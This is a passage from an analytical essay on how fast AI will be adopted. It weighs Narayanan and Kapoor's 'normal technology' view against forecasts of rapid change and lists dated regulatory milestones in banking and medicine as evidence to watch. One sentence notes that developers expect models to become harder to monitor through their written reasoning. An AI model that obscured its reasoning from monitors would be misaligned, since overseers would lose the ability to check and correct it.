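The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development, and both from adoption and the organisational changes that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

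In high-stakes uses, they argue, safety limits how fast a product can improve, because developers learn from its use but can't release a dangerous product widely just to learn faster. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put only so many imperfect cars on public roads at each stage.

Legibility is only part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that complex models are hard to test, and better tests could solve that problem without explaining individual outputs. Slow adoption in medicine or finance would therefore not by itself show that demand for legible reasoning caused it.

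Both authors still held this view in 2026. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

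Kapoor and colleagues now treat obstacles as the start of an analysis. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether trials could be faster. One could study explanations the same way, by asking what a bank supervisor uses them for and whether a test would serve that purpose sooner.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will overcome such obstacles. It could do much of the work that slows adoption, such as connecting old computer systems, running validation studies and preparing regulatory applications. Companies built around AI could also take customers from slower competitors. One Metaculus forecaster expects this to take several years, and notes that the number of American photo-processing workers halved between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had made most of their work unnecessary.

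Competitive pressure is weaker where newcomers must follow the same laws as existing firms, a protection the photo-processing firms did not have. A lender built around AI must send the same adverse action notices as an old bank, and a new online clinic needs someone legally allowed to prescribe.

More capable AI could also make models more legible by speeding up research into how they work, but developers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

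*AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 essay criticising Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are "probably closer to right than wrong" in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The two views seem easier to combine for regulated work over the next few years. AI companies could automate their own research in 2027 without any outsider's permission, while American lenders could still be using scorecards to refuse credit in 2030 because of a law that nobody has proposed to repeal. The views diverge in the 2030s, because forecasts for that decade depend on whether years of very capable AI would have led legislators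 and supervisors to change the rules.

### Dates to watch

Forecasters need different evidence for each stage of deployment. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help people, early adoption with surveys, and society's later adaptation with economic statistics. A record score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence about AI use in hospitals next year.

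Three forecasts about the general speed of change can be checked fairly soon. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if no one slows development. LEAP's experts expected AI to assist 8% of US work hours in 2027. Metaculus's forecasters expect US employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. If the superhuman researcher arrives on time but AI-assisted work hours and employment barely change, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption, at least for the first year or two.

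None of these isolates the demand for legible reasoning. The following would do so better:

| Date | What to watch | Evidence that the demand delays AI | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | Utah's AI prescription pilots | The state requires an explanation of each renewal before it ends full review | The state ends full review because of audit results |
| From May 2027 | Canada's new rules on banks' models | Canadian banks drop opaque models that US banks keep | Banks in both countries use similar models |
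| From December 2, 2027 | EU duties for high-risk AI, including credit scoring | Lenders return to simpler models or human decisions | Lenders keep complex models and tell applicants which changes would have altered the result |
| Probably 2028 | The next Bank of England survey, if it stays on its two-year cycle | The share of firms with largely unsupervised agents is still near 2%, and firms blame explainability | The share is much higher, or firms blame data and security |
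| 2031 | Autonomous credit decisions, which 76% of surveyed bank leaders expected at scale by then | Banks automate approvals but leave refusals to staff or scorecards | Banks let language models refuse applicants and courts accept the reasons |

The comparison between Canada and the United States may be the most informative, because some banks, such as TD and BMO, lend in both countries. If one of them used an opaque model for its American customers but not for similar Canadian ones, its data, skills and budget would be unlikely to explain the difference. Differences in privacy or consumer law might explain it, so a forecaster would also want to know what the bank's validators had objected to.
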